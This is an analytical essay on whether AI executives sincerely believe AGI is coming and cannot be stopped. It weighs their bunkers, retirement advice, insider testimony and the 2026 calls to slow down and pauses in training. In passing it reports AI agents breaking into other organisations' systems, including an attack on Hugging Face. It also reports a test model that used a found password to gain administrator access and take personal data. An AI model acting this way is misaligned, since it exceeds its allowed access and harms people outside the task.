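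Rich people can also buy things without thinking much about them. Altman told Von that he once gave a small deposit to help out a start-up in cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He never followed up and has no arrangement in place.

Some preparations would be more revealing because they cost the buyer a larger share of his wealth. Osnos spent a night in a former missile silo in Kansas that a developer had converted into underground flats costing about $3 million each. A buyer with $30 million would be spending a tenth of his wealth, and has presumably thought harder about disaster than a billionaire who buys the same flat. Huffman had laser eye surgery because he thought it would improve his chances in a disaster. Surgery is harder to dismiss as a whim, though it also meant he no longer had to wear contact lenses.

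### Rich people outside AI

Preparing for disaster reveals little about AI executives in particular if other rich people do it just as often. Few of the billionaires in Hoffman's estimate ran AI companies in 2017. Osnos also found hedge-fund managers preparing, and IMD's *What tech’s survivalist billionaires should be doing instead* quotes the head of an investment firm who keeps a helicopter fuelled and has a bunker with filtered air.

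The market for bunkers was also growing before ChatGPT. The bunker builder Rising S told Insider in 2021 that it had sold 200 of its 232 high-end models in the previous five years. Mendoza (2024), in *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now*, reported strong demand from private buyers worried about nuclear war.

Nobody has counted how many AI executives have shelters, or how many equally rich people in other industries do. But suppose Hoffman's guess is right and 50% of billionaires who don't fear AI make some preparation anyway, compared with 60% of those who do. Learning that an executive has made a preparation such as a shelter would then raise the probability that he fears AI from 50% to about 55% (a likelihood ratio of 1.2).

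The ratio could even be below 1. When an interviewer asked Altman in 2023 whether AI worried him enough to have a bunker, he answered, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong." If he is right, someone who expects AI to kill everybody has less reason to build a shelter than someone who expects a nuclear war, because only the second person can hope to survive in one.

### Telling journalists about it

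Much of what is known about these preparations comes from executives who chose to talk about them. Altman, a founder of OpenAI, may have enjoyed seeming far-sighted when he told a magazine about his gas masks in 2016, and it suited him to have people think of AI as a serious danger. If that was his purpose, he undermined it soon afterwards by telling Business Insider that his preparations were all for fun.

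By 2023 Altman had a popular product and good reason to sound calm, and he has since denied having a bunker. Zuckerberg has always had the same reason, because users and investors might worry if the head of Meta seemed to be preparing for the end of the world. Their denials are therefore as hard to trust as Altman's original boast.

Actions that an executive tried to hide are better evidence, since he can't have meant them to impress anyone. Zuckerberg's non-disclosure agreements make it unlikely that he built the shelter for publicity, but they don't show why he did build it, and very rich people often ask builders to keep quiet about their homes. In his 2022 book *Survival of the Richest*, the writer Douglas Rushkoff describes five wealthy men who invited him to a secret location and questioned him about surviving a disaster. The men weren't performing for the public, but Rushkoff doesn't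 name them. The disasters he lists include social unrest, a solar storm and a virus, but not AI.

### Retirement, children and college

Musk drew attention in January 2026 by telling listeners of a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because AI and robots would make everything abundant (Fortune, 2026). Market Realist's *Elon Musk says people shouldn't save up for retirement* quotes a condition he attached: "If any of the things that we've said are true".

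Following that advice is a much bigger gamble than buying a gas mask. Suppose a 45-year-old can spend $10,000 now or invest it and have $26,500 at 65, after inflation. If a dollar is equally useful to him at either age, he should stop saving only if he thinks there is more than about a 62% chance that money will be worthless by then. The threshold is higher for someone who would retire poor without the savings. An AI engineer of modest means who stopped saving would be showing a lot of confidence in his forecast.

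Musk takes no such risk. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* contrasts his advice with his court fight for a pay package worth $139 billion. Rogelberg (2026) reports that in June he again said money would one day stop mattering, just as the SpaceX share sale made him the first trillionaire. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because the pay package was in Tesla stock options, and the shares they buy carry votes. A man who thought money would soon be worthless could still want those shares for control of the company.

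A few people close to the industry say they have acted on such beliefs. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told the Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, gave a similar reason, though he also thought full automation might make savings pointless. Both accounts are self-reported, and neither man runs an AI company.

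Soares's case also shows why even a real sacrifice may not be evidence that someone thinks AI is unstoppable. He campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI research, so he must think governments could stop it. But he expects that they won't, which is why he doesn't save money.

Altman's family life is even weaker evidence of what he believes. When he spoke to Von, he had a four-month-old son and said he was telling everybody to have a lot of children. That fits poorly with a strong expectation of extinction, although people do have children in frightening times, and he didn't say that AI had affected his decision. He also doubted that his son would go to college. But Altman left college halfway through and already thinks it isn't working well for most people, and his son won't be old enough to go until about 2043.

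### Choices that would be better evidence

One way to test whether an executive believes the arrival claim is to look for long-term plans that make sense only if AGI doesn't arrive. For example, he might privately encourage his daughter to spend twelve years training as a surgeon, or invest a large part of his fortune in call centres and agree not to sell for twenty years. Either choice would count against his sincerity if he was telling the public that AI would soon do nearly all human work. The advice to his daughter would be the better test, because he can spread his money across several possible futures but she can choose only one career.

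Testing the "unstoppable" claim is harder, because people who expect AI to arrive will make many of the same plans whether or not they think governments could prevent it. An executive's preparations for a ban would help to show which he believes. If he thought governments might halt AI research, he might ask for a contract that paid him if they closed his laboratory, or buy shares in businesses that would benefit from a ban. Someone who was sure no government could enforce a ban wouldn't pay much for either. He would also have little reason to give his own money to a campaign for a treaty, unless he wanted the credit for supporting one.

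## What insiders report about executives' beliefs

Colleagues sometimes hear an executive say what he thinks, while outsiders have to infer it from evidence such as his share sales. In 2025 and 2026, a number of people who had worked at AI companies spoke publicly about them. Most described their own beliefs or the mood among staff, which they were well placed to know. Very few reported what a named executive had said in private, which would be the best evidence of whether executives mean what they say. Nearly all the testimony comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

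### Staff who say they are afraid

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years researching how to train models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two colleagues who backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

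Hubinger's figure is not unusual. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Many of the respondents worked at universities, and they answered before ChatGPT existed.

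Coxon also said that many executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". If fear were only a sales pitch, executives would presumably sound more frightened in public than in private, and he reports the opposite. But he named nobody, and executives also have reasons to sound worried in front of their staff. Anthropic attracts researchers who worry about AI, and an executive who voices the same worry will find it easier to keep them. Coxon himself had moved there from OpenAI because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal in Greek.

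Coxon doesn't think AI is unstoppable. He described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible, which is the "someone worse" claim. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, his colleagues sincerely fear their rivals, even though that fear also serves their interests.

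He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed his posts in Turkish, shows that he was optimistic about coordination. He thought warning shots such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and thought doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

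Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had resigned in February, warning that the world was in peril. Business Today reports that he left for reasons similar to Coxon's, but his resignation letter was about much more than AI. He wrote about a series of connected crises and the difficulty of living by one's values, and he planned to turn to poetry. The letter has little bearing on whether anyone can stop AI.

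Insiders have said less about executives at other companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, said on a podcast in 2025 that many people at big companies were playing down the risks in public, but that Hassabis really understood them. Hinton was giving a favourable opinion of a former colleague's view of the danger. Insiders have said even less about what Zuckerberg, Nadella, Huang and Musk privately think of AGI.

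### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signers included Amodei and two of his co-founders. Willison later counted 1,324 names, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

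The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

The signers would be unlikely to ask for a way to slow AI if they were sure none could work, so they seem to reject the strict claim that its pace is unstoppable. They do accept the weaker claim that no single company or country can slow it alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Someone could still sign while believing that AGI is certain to arrive eventually.

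Signing the 2026 letter carried little risk for employees. Anthropic's chief executive had signed it himself, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios. Staff letters can also reflect pressure. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, most of the company's employees signed a letter telling the board to resign. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who didn't sign, said there had been pressure to do so. The 2026 letter asked for much less, so managers had less reason to pressure anyone.

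### What Karen Hao found at OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 260 people for her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. About 90 of them were current or former OpenAI staff, according to Intelligibberish's *90 OpenAI Employees Told Her the Truth. Here's What They Said* (2026). She first assumed that talk of utopia and extinction was just rhetoric. She said in a Mashable interview, reprinted in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), that some people may be saying it for effect but that others "genuinely believe these things". One person told her that the world would be perfect after AGI. Others' voices quivered as they described how it could destroy humanity.

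Hao's finding is more persuasive because she had expected the opposite. She is one of the industry's harshest critics, and she thinks talk of doom and utopia makes AI seem inevitable and helps a small group keep control of it. Her argument would have been simpler if none of the people talking this way had believed what they said.

She also followed some OpenAI employees for years and told Big Think that their beliefs had "dramatically shifted" since they joined. They spent every day among capable people who all believed fervently in the work, which she thinks is hard to resist. She compares them to characters in the science-fiction novel *Dune*, where people invent a myth to gain power and even the man it is about comes to believe it. This fits the theory of motivated belief, except that in her account colleagues seem to have influenced people more than money did.

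The believers disagreed about whether AGI would be wonderful or terrible. But in a transcript in The Singju Post, Hao says both sides thought it was coming soon and concluded that they had to be the ones to control it. That conclusion is close to the "someone worse" claim.

In IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, Hao describes Sutskever as an absolutist who thought a large enough neural network would develop humanlike intelligence, and Altman as someone who approached AI as an entrepreneur. At two staff retreats, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing an AGI that had seemed good but turned out to be deceitful. His audience was staff rather than investors, though he may still have been performing.

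Altman's beliefs are harder to judge. In Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, Hao discusses a 2013 blog post in which Altman quoted the saying that "the most successful people build religions". Altman was praising founders who care more about a mission than about having a company. Some readers take the quotation as a sign that he regards belief as a tool, but a sincere founder might offer the same praise.

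Altman didn't take part in the book, so Hao's account of him comes from other people. She says OpenAI spent almost six months discussing whether to cooperate and then refused. Just before the book came out, Altman wrote on X that no book gets everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things".

### Altman's candour

When OpenAI's board fired Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In testimony for the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said the problem was a "pattern of behavior" involving "his honesty and candor", according to Fortune (2026).

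Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo for the directors. In a deposition on October 1, 2025, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". But much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever hadn't checked her stories with the other people in them. Doing so "didn't occur to me", he said, and he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". When a lawyer asked what Altman had lied about in one episode, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

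These accusations are about management. If they are true, Altman's public statements about AI also deserve less trust, but the accusations aren't evidence that he privately believes the opposite.

The deposition is more useful as evidence of what Sutskever himself believes. He said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at getting power, and that it will be "like choosing between different politicians". He assumed that AGI would arrive, though the lawyer had not asked him whether it would.

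He also described a meeting after the firing where executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. The executives' argument makes sense if someone was going to build AGI anyway and the world needed OpenAI to do it first. But they may also have been thinking about their jobs and shares.

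Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people close to Altman for a New Yorker investigation published in 2026. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow says Altman often works out what a listener wants and tells them he wants it too. Farrow also says most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on Altman to tell the truth, even about trivial things. Colleagues remembered that he claimed to be a champion table-tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office.

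Farrow says Altman seems to believe his optimistic projections "as he says them", and can move easily from one version of reality to another. He doesn't conclude that Altman's predictions are lies. If he's right, Altman may be sincere whenever he speaks, but it would be hard to say what he believes the rest of the time.

Altman disputes parts of this picture. He told the two writers that the table-tennis remark was probably a joke, that he had a tendency to please people, and that he had adapted as circumstances changed. He said so many safety researchers left because his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. A law firm that investigated the firing for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that his conduct had not required the board to remove him.

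If one of Altman's many critics had heard him call AGI a fantasy in private, Hao or the New Yorker could have made it their headline, and neither did. To illustrate with invented numbers, if such a story had a 40% chance of coming out by now if he privately doubted AGI, and a 2% chance if he believed in it, then its absence is about 1.6 times as likely if he believes (0.98 ÷ 0.60). That would raise an even chance that he believes in AGI to about 62%. This reasoning is weaker for the "unstoppable" claim, because a private remark that governments could probably slow AI down would have been much less of a scandal.

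### Insiders who describe a pitch

Some of the same testimony supports the view that executives used this talk to get what they wanted. Marantz says that in OpenAI's early years Altman asked for regulation because his technology was terrifying, and that this was "a counterintuitively very good sales pitch". It worked even better for recruiting. The scientists most capable of building advanced AI were among the most frightened of it, and many of the writers' sources say Altman therefore had to tell them he was just as scared. The pitch worked on Sutskever because he really was afraid, and he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join.

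Hao used to think that OpenAI had started with good intentions and gone wrong later. She now thinks Musk and Altman wanted from the beginning to replace Google as the dominant AI developer, and "came up with a really good story" to justify it. If she is right, the "someone worse" claim was a cover for ambition. The founders could still have expected AGI, since expecting it would have made them much more ambitious.

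Coxon's remark about paranoia also supports this side of the argument. He accepts that people at Anthropic fear what their rivals would do, but he has seen that fear help them justify going faster.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model, shows why it can be misleading to ask what a company believes. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full model, saying people might misuse it. Many outside experts called this a publicity stunt. Hao eventually concluded that employees who feared AI had led the decision and were sincere. Colleagues who had never wanted to withhold the model were annoyed at being criticised for it. She thinks both groups changed their minds a little after an open version appeared and caused no catastrophe.

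No executive told any of these witnesses that AGI was only a story. They saw that talk of AGI was useful and that Altman adjusted it to his listeners, and they inferred his motives from that.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Employees with shares in an AI company gain when people think its technology is powerful. Hubinger and Marks spoke out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one, which an employee trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to say.

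People who have left may have grudges. Sutskever tried to remove Altman, failed, and now runs a competitor. But he also signed a letter supporting Altman's return within days of helping to fire him. He later testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that the interest had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. It is hard to say which way these conflicting interests would bias him.

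Repeated rumours can also make a claim seem to have more witnesses than it has. Farrow and Marantz found people across the industry repeating damaging stories about Altman's private life as common knowledge. They investigated for months, found no evidence for the stories, and reported that rivals, including intermediaries for Musk, were spreading them. The complaints about Altman's honesty are better supported because many people described their own dealings with him.

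If other former OpenAI employees heard executives admit to doubts about AGI, they had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat, though Vox published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

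Believers are also more likely to apply to AI companies, and once hired they influence one another. Hao told The Intercept (2026) that San Francisco is "an extreme bubble" with an "incredible amount of homogeneity". Survey statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined opinion is worth as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With 1,324 signers and a modest correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. Even a million signers would still be worth only about ten. The signatures are good evidence that many employees are worried, but much weaker evidence that they are right to be.

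Sincere insiders have been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months from runaway self-improvement.

### What speaking out cost them

Defenders of these witnesses reply that some of them gave up money to speak. That is true of a few.

| Witness | What he gave up or risked | What he kept |
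|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | His job, and Anthropic shares due in two months | Shares in OpenAI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | His job at OpenAI, and shares worth most of his family's wealth | The shares, after OpenAI changed its policy |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, 2026 | Possibly their employer's goodwill | Their jobs |
| Ilya Sutskever, 2025 | Little, since he had already left and had to testify | A stake in OpenAI |

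Kokotajlo took the biggest known risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He thought he would lose his shares, and he couldn't have known that the company would back down. Reports of Sharma's resignation don't mention him losing any shares.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees have to stay for six before they receive any shares. He told Axios he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he would still profit if OpenAI's rose. Nobody has published what he gave up. If he had been promised $4 million in shares over four years, he could have collected $500,000 of it by staying two more months and then posting the same warning.

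Coxon's sacrifice makes it more likely that he believes what he says about the danger, but he could be honest and still have misread what executives think. As he left, he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", which he would have had much less reason to do if he had thought the outcome really was "unstoppable".

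## What the 2026 calls to slow down show

Four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. Amodei had previously written that nobody could stop AI or even slow it much. His change of position is close to a natural test of whether he believed that. Someone who honestly changes his mind can usually say what he learned, and it should bear on the claim he is giving up. But if he made the claim only because it was useful, he may drop it when a different one becomes more useful.

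The 2026 calls to slow down are mostly evidence about one executive, because few others took a clear public position both before and after them. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he did not reverse his position by supporting a slowdown in 2026. Altman made the "unstoppable" claim in a private email in 2015. Hassabis has mostly talked about when AGI will arrive, which is a separate question from whether it is inevitable.

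### From "can't stop the bus" to "must pace"

Amodei wrote in an April 2025 essay about understanding how AI models work internally, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In a January 2026 essay, he ruled out even a substantial slowdown because rivals and authoritarian states would carry on. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On The Adolescence of Technology* called the January essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work".

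Anthropic changed its own rules in the same direction. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough, but on February 24 it adopted a new policy without that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world should keep the option to slow down. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark pointed to nuclear diplomacy, in which fierce rivals had agreed on limits. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which preceded his September essay, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The comparison treats the speed of AI as a given and implies that governments should move faster.

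In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei asked the companies to slow down too. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, since some of this coordination is legally difficult.
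3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the proposal, and that Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Donald Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

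In a sequel published on November 30, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a law that would limit how fast companies could use AI to build its own successors. The same day, OpenAI published a statement signed by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier developers to promise the same. OpenAI gave no threshold or timeline and named nobody to enforce the promise. Still, by saying it might never build superintelligence, OpenAI treated the technology as something people can decline to build.

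### What Amodei took back

Slowing AI would mean taking longer over each improvement, while stopping it would mean no longer training more capable models. Amodei has never withdrawn his claim that stopping is infeasible. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that progress would still seem fast.

He did abandon the claim that nobody could slow AI substantially. In January he gave powerful AI a decent chance of arriving within one to two years. In September he said that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A delay of that length could double the wait, which is substantial, so it is hard to argue that he only ever ruled out a bigger slowdown than the one he now wants.

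Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had started to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both are reasons to want a slowdown, but his objection in January was that nobody could enforce one. Faster AI research may even make enforcement harder, because a country would gain more from each month of cheating. The attack could have helped by frightening governments into cooperating, as Coxon hoped, but their first response wasn't encouraging.

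The evaluators are a better answer to the January objection, since they could check whether a company was keeping to an agreed limit. But Amodei's precedent for them is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and he could have made that comparison in January. It seems more likely that he overstated the obstacles to a slowdown than that a slowdown became possible between January and September.

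China remains the hardest part of Amodei's plan. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China continued at full speed, a one-year delay would erase that lead and a two-year delay would put the Americans behind. The extra time he wants therefore depends on China agreeing to slow down or on export controls holding it back. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and doubts that China would push far past the current frontier by itself.

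On thezvi, Mowshowitz also asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. He presumes that Amodei would say no. If so, Amodei's real objection is that he doesn't want a pause, and calling it infeasible lets him avoid defending that less popular view.

Zuckerberg and Huang didn't join the calls to slow down. ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Huang argued in July that slowing AI would be a mistake, which is different from saying it couldn't be done. Neither had relied on the "unstoppable" claim as heavily as Amodei, so they had less to take back.

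Their position also suits their companies. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers are racing, and Meta would find it harder to catch up if everyone slowed down. But xAI also trails the leaders, and Musk supported the slowdown, so commercial interest alone is a poor guide to who took which side.

### Had the facts changed?

The simplest explanation is that Amodei honestly changed his mind in response to new events. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Google's models had done so in May, but the company disclosed it only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

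Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's later prospectus, four of the company's models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to an outside system and then obtained someone's personal data. Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving the internet connection on and said it had found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

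METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also found evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. It studied Anthropic from the inside between August 12 and October 29 and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Tech Trenches, METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published its findings in November, too late to have influenced the September essay, though Amodei could presumably see the company's internal data all along.

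The main problem with this explanation is that Amodei had already expected much of what happened. In January he thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away, so he should also have expected AI to accelerate AI research. Seeing something happen can persuade people more than predicting it does, and the attack on Hugging Face came only two months before his essay. But if a predictable event changed his mind, he probably hadn't thought hard enough about it when he called a slowdown untenable.

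### Was he preparing to sell shares?

A less charitable explanation is that the calls for a slowdown helped Anthropic sell shares and shape rules that would burden its rivals. Alberto notes that some people read the September essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (initial public offering). The programmer behind Tech Trenches argues for this explanation based on the timing. Anthropic submitted its confidential prospectus on June 1 and published its essay on slowing down on June 4. Amodei's first essay on pacing came ten days before the company released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after its shares began trading.

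Coincidences like these are easy to find when a company often launches or sells something. Suppose Anthropic releases a model or raises money twelve times a year, and an essay counts as close if it appears within eleven days before or after one of those events. Those periods could cover up to 276 days, or 76% of the year, so three essays published on random dates would all fall near an event up to 43% of the time. The author concedes that he can't prove anyone timed the essays to match the events.

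The theory also fits the other companies badly. Musk backed the slowdown in September, after SpaceX had sold its shares in June, and Altman backed it while postponing OpenAI's listing. If Amodei hoped his essay would raise Anthropic's valuation, there's little sign that it did. Yeni Şafak reports that the company's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October. Slowing growth explains at least part of that drop, so the essay may have helped a little, but no one can tell.

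The charge about rivals is more serious. The law Amodei proposed in November would make companies at or near the frontier wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and would let a government agency block a model that lacked adequate safeguards. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford these restrictions much more easily than one trying to catch up.

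In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing Congress a much weaker draft bill. The bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state rules, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

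Tech Trenches treats the leaked draft as the better guide to what Anthropic wants. That's reasonable, because the company didn't write it for the public. But Anthropic may also have changed its position after people criticised the draft. In November, Amodei wrote that complying with a new AI law should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. A company seeking only its own advantage would have left that out. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed with him.

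### Was the pace always a choice?

Critics can also argue that 2026 disproved the "unstoppable" claim, since companies slowed down even though competition supposedly left them no choice but to continue. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but later that year it delayed a major training run. OpenAI suspended some of its training in August.

This shows that each company can choose its own pace, but Amodei argued in January that one company's restraint hardly changes the pace of the industry. In November he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, the delay could erase nearly half of Anthropic's lead. But the same small gap also supports his January argument, because rivals that close will soon reach the same point, so the delay does little to slow AI down. A narrower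 gap makes waiting a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic while reducing the benefit to the world.

It is still unclear whether everyone could slow down together. In September Trump and Xi both rejected the idea, as Amodei had predicted in January. Governments have moved a little since then, though nothing so far has slowed anyone down. In his November essay Amodei welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and said that the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies had called for steps similar to embedding evaluators. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for restrictions were building in Washington as the balance of power was about to shift.

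Publishing an essay also takes little effort, so Amodei could ask for a slowdown even if he thought there was only a 5% chance of getting one. His essays are incompatible with being certain that nobody can slow AI down, but he may still think a slowdown is very unlikely.

### What the pauses cost

Actions are stronger evidence of what executives believe than essays are. In August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28. In September it paused other work on its most capable models after further trouble with its agents. It also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to the Los Angeles Times, had done poorly in safety evaluations.

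These pauses probably cost OpenAI more than anything Altman has said, but it didn't have much choice. Its agents had broken into another company, and it would have been under pressure to respond even if its executives thought the long-term danger was nonsense. A company that sold businesses a model that ignores its instructions would also risk losing customers and being sued. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it takes this kind of failure seriously, but it's only weak evidence that its leaders fear a catastrophe.

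Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is weaker evidence still. He called a listing that year "ill-advised", and the Los Angeles Times linked the decision to mounting safety risks. But reports suggested that a 2026 listing had been unlikely anyway, in which case he gave up very little. Yeni Şafak gives a commercial motive, saying OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic. Altman may have had both reasons, since public shareholders might well press a company to release models before they are safe, and it also makes business sense to let a competitor test the market first.

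Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing on November 19. It raised about $107 billion, including money from a private sale of shares to other companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to secure the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy, and to make the model behave more reliably as intended. He added that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

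Anthropic had already told investors, in the risk factors of its October 26 prospectus, that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It warned that delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, but in November Amodei presented the same delay as an example of responsible leadership. Some reports described the delay as a pause that had already happened, but according to the dates Amodei gave, the training wasn't due to begin until November.

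Both descriptions can be true, since a sacrifice for safety is also a risk to profits. But Anthropic said in the prospectus that it wanted to protect its weights from theft, and the Hindustan Times report adds that it wanted to protect its intellectual property. A company that saw no danger in AI would also want to prevent the theft of its most valuable asset. In his November essay, Amodei added the goal of making the model behave as intended. That work is better evidence that he worries about AI itself, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the six weeks it will take.

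A six-week delay also offsets only part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as a year earlier, and all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, they would still improve about 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46 ÷ 52). The actual slowdown is likely to be smaller, because the company can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

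Anthropic kept releasing models while it talked about slowing down. Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before the listing. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so delaying the next one will cost it some revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. If the delay reduced sales by a tenth for six weeks, Anthropic would lose roughly $0.8 billion. A reputation for safety that raised the price in its public offering by 1% would have brought in about as much.

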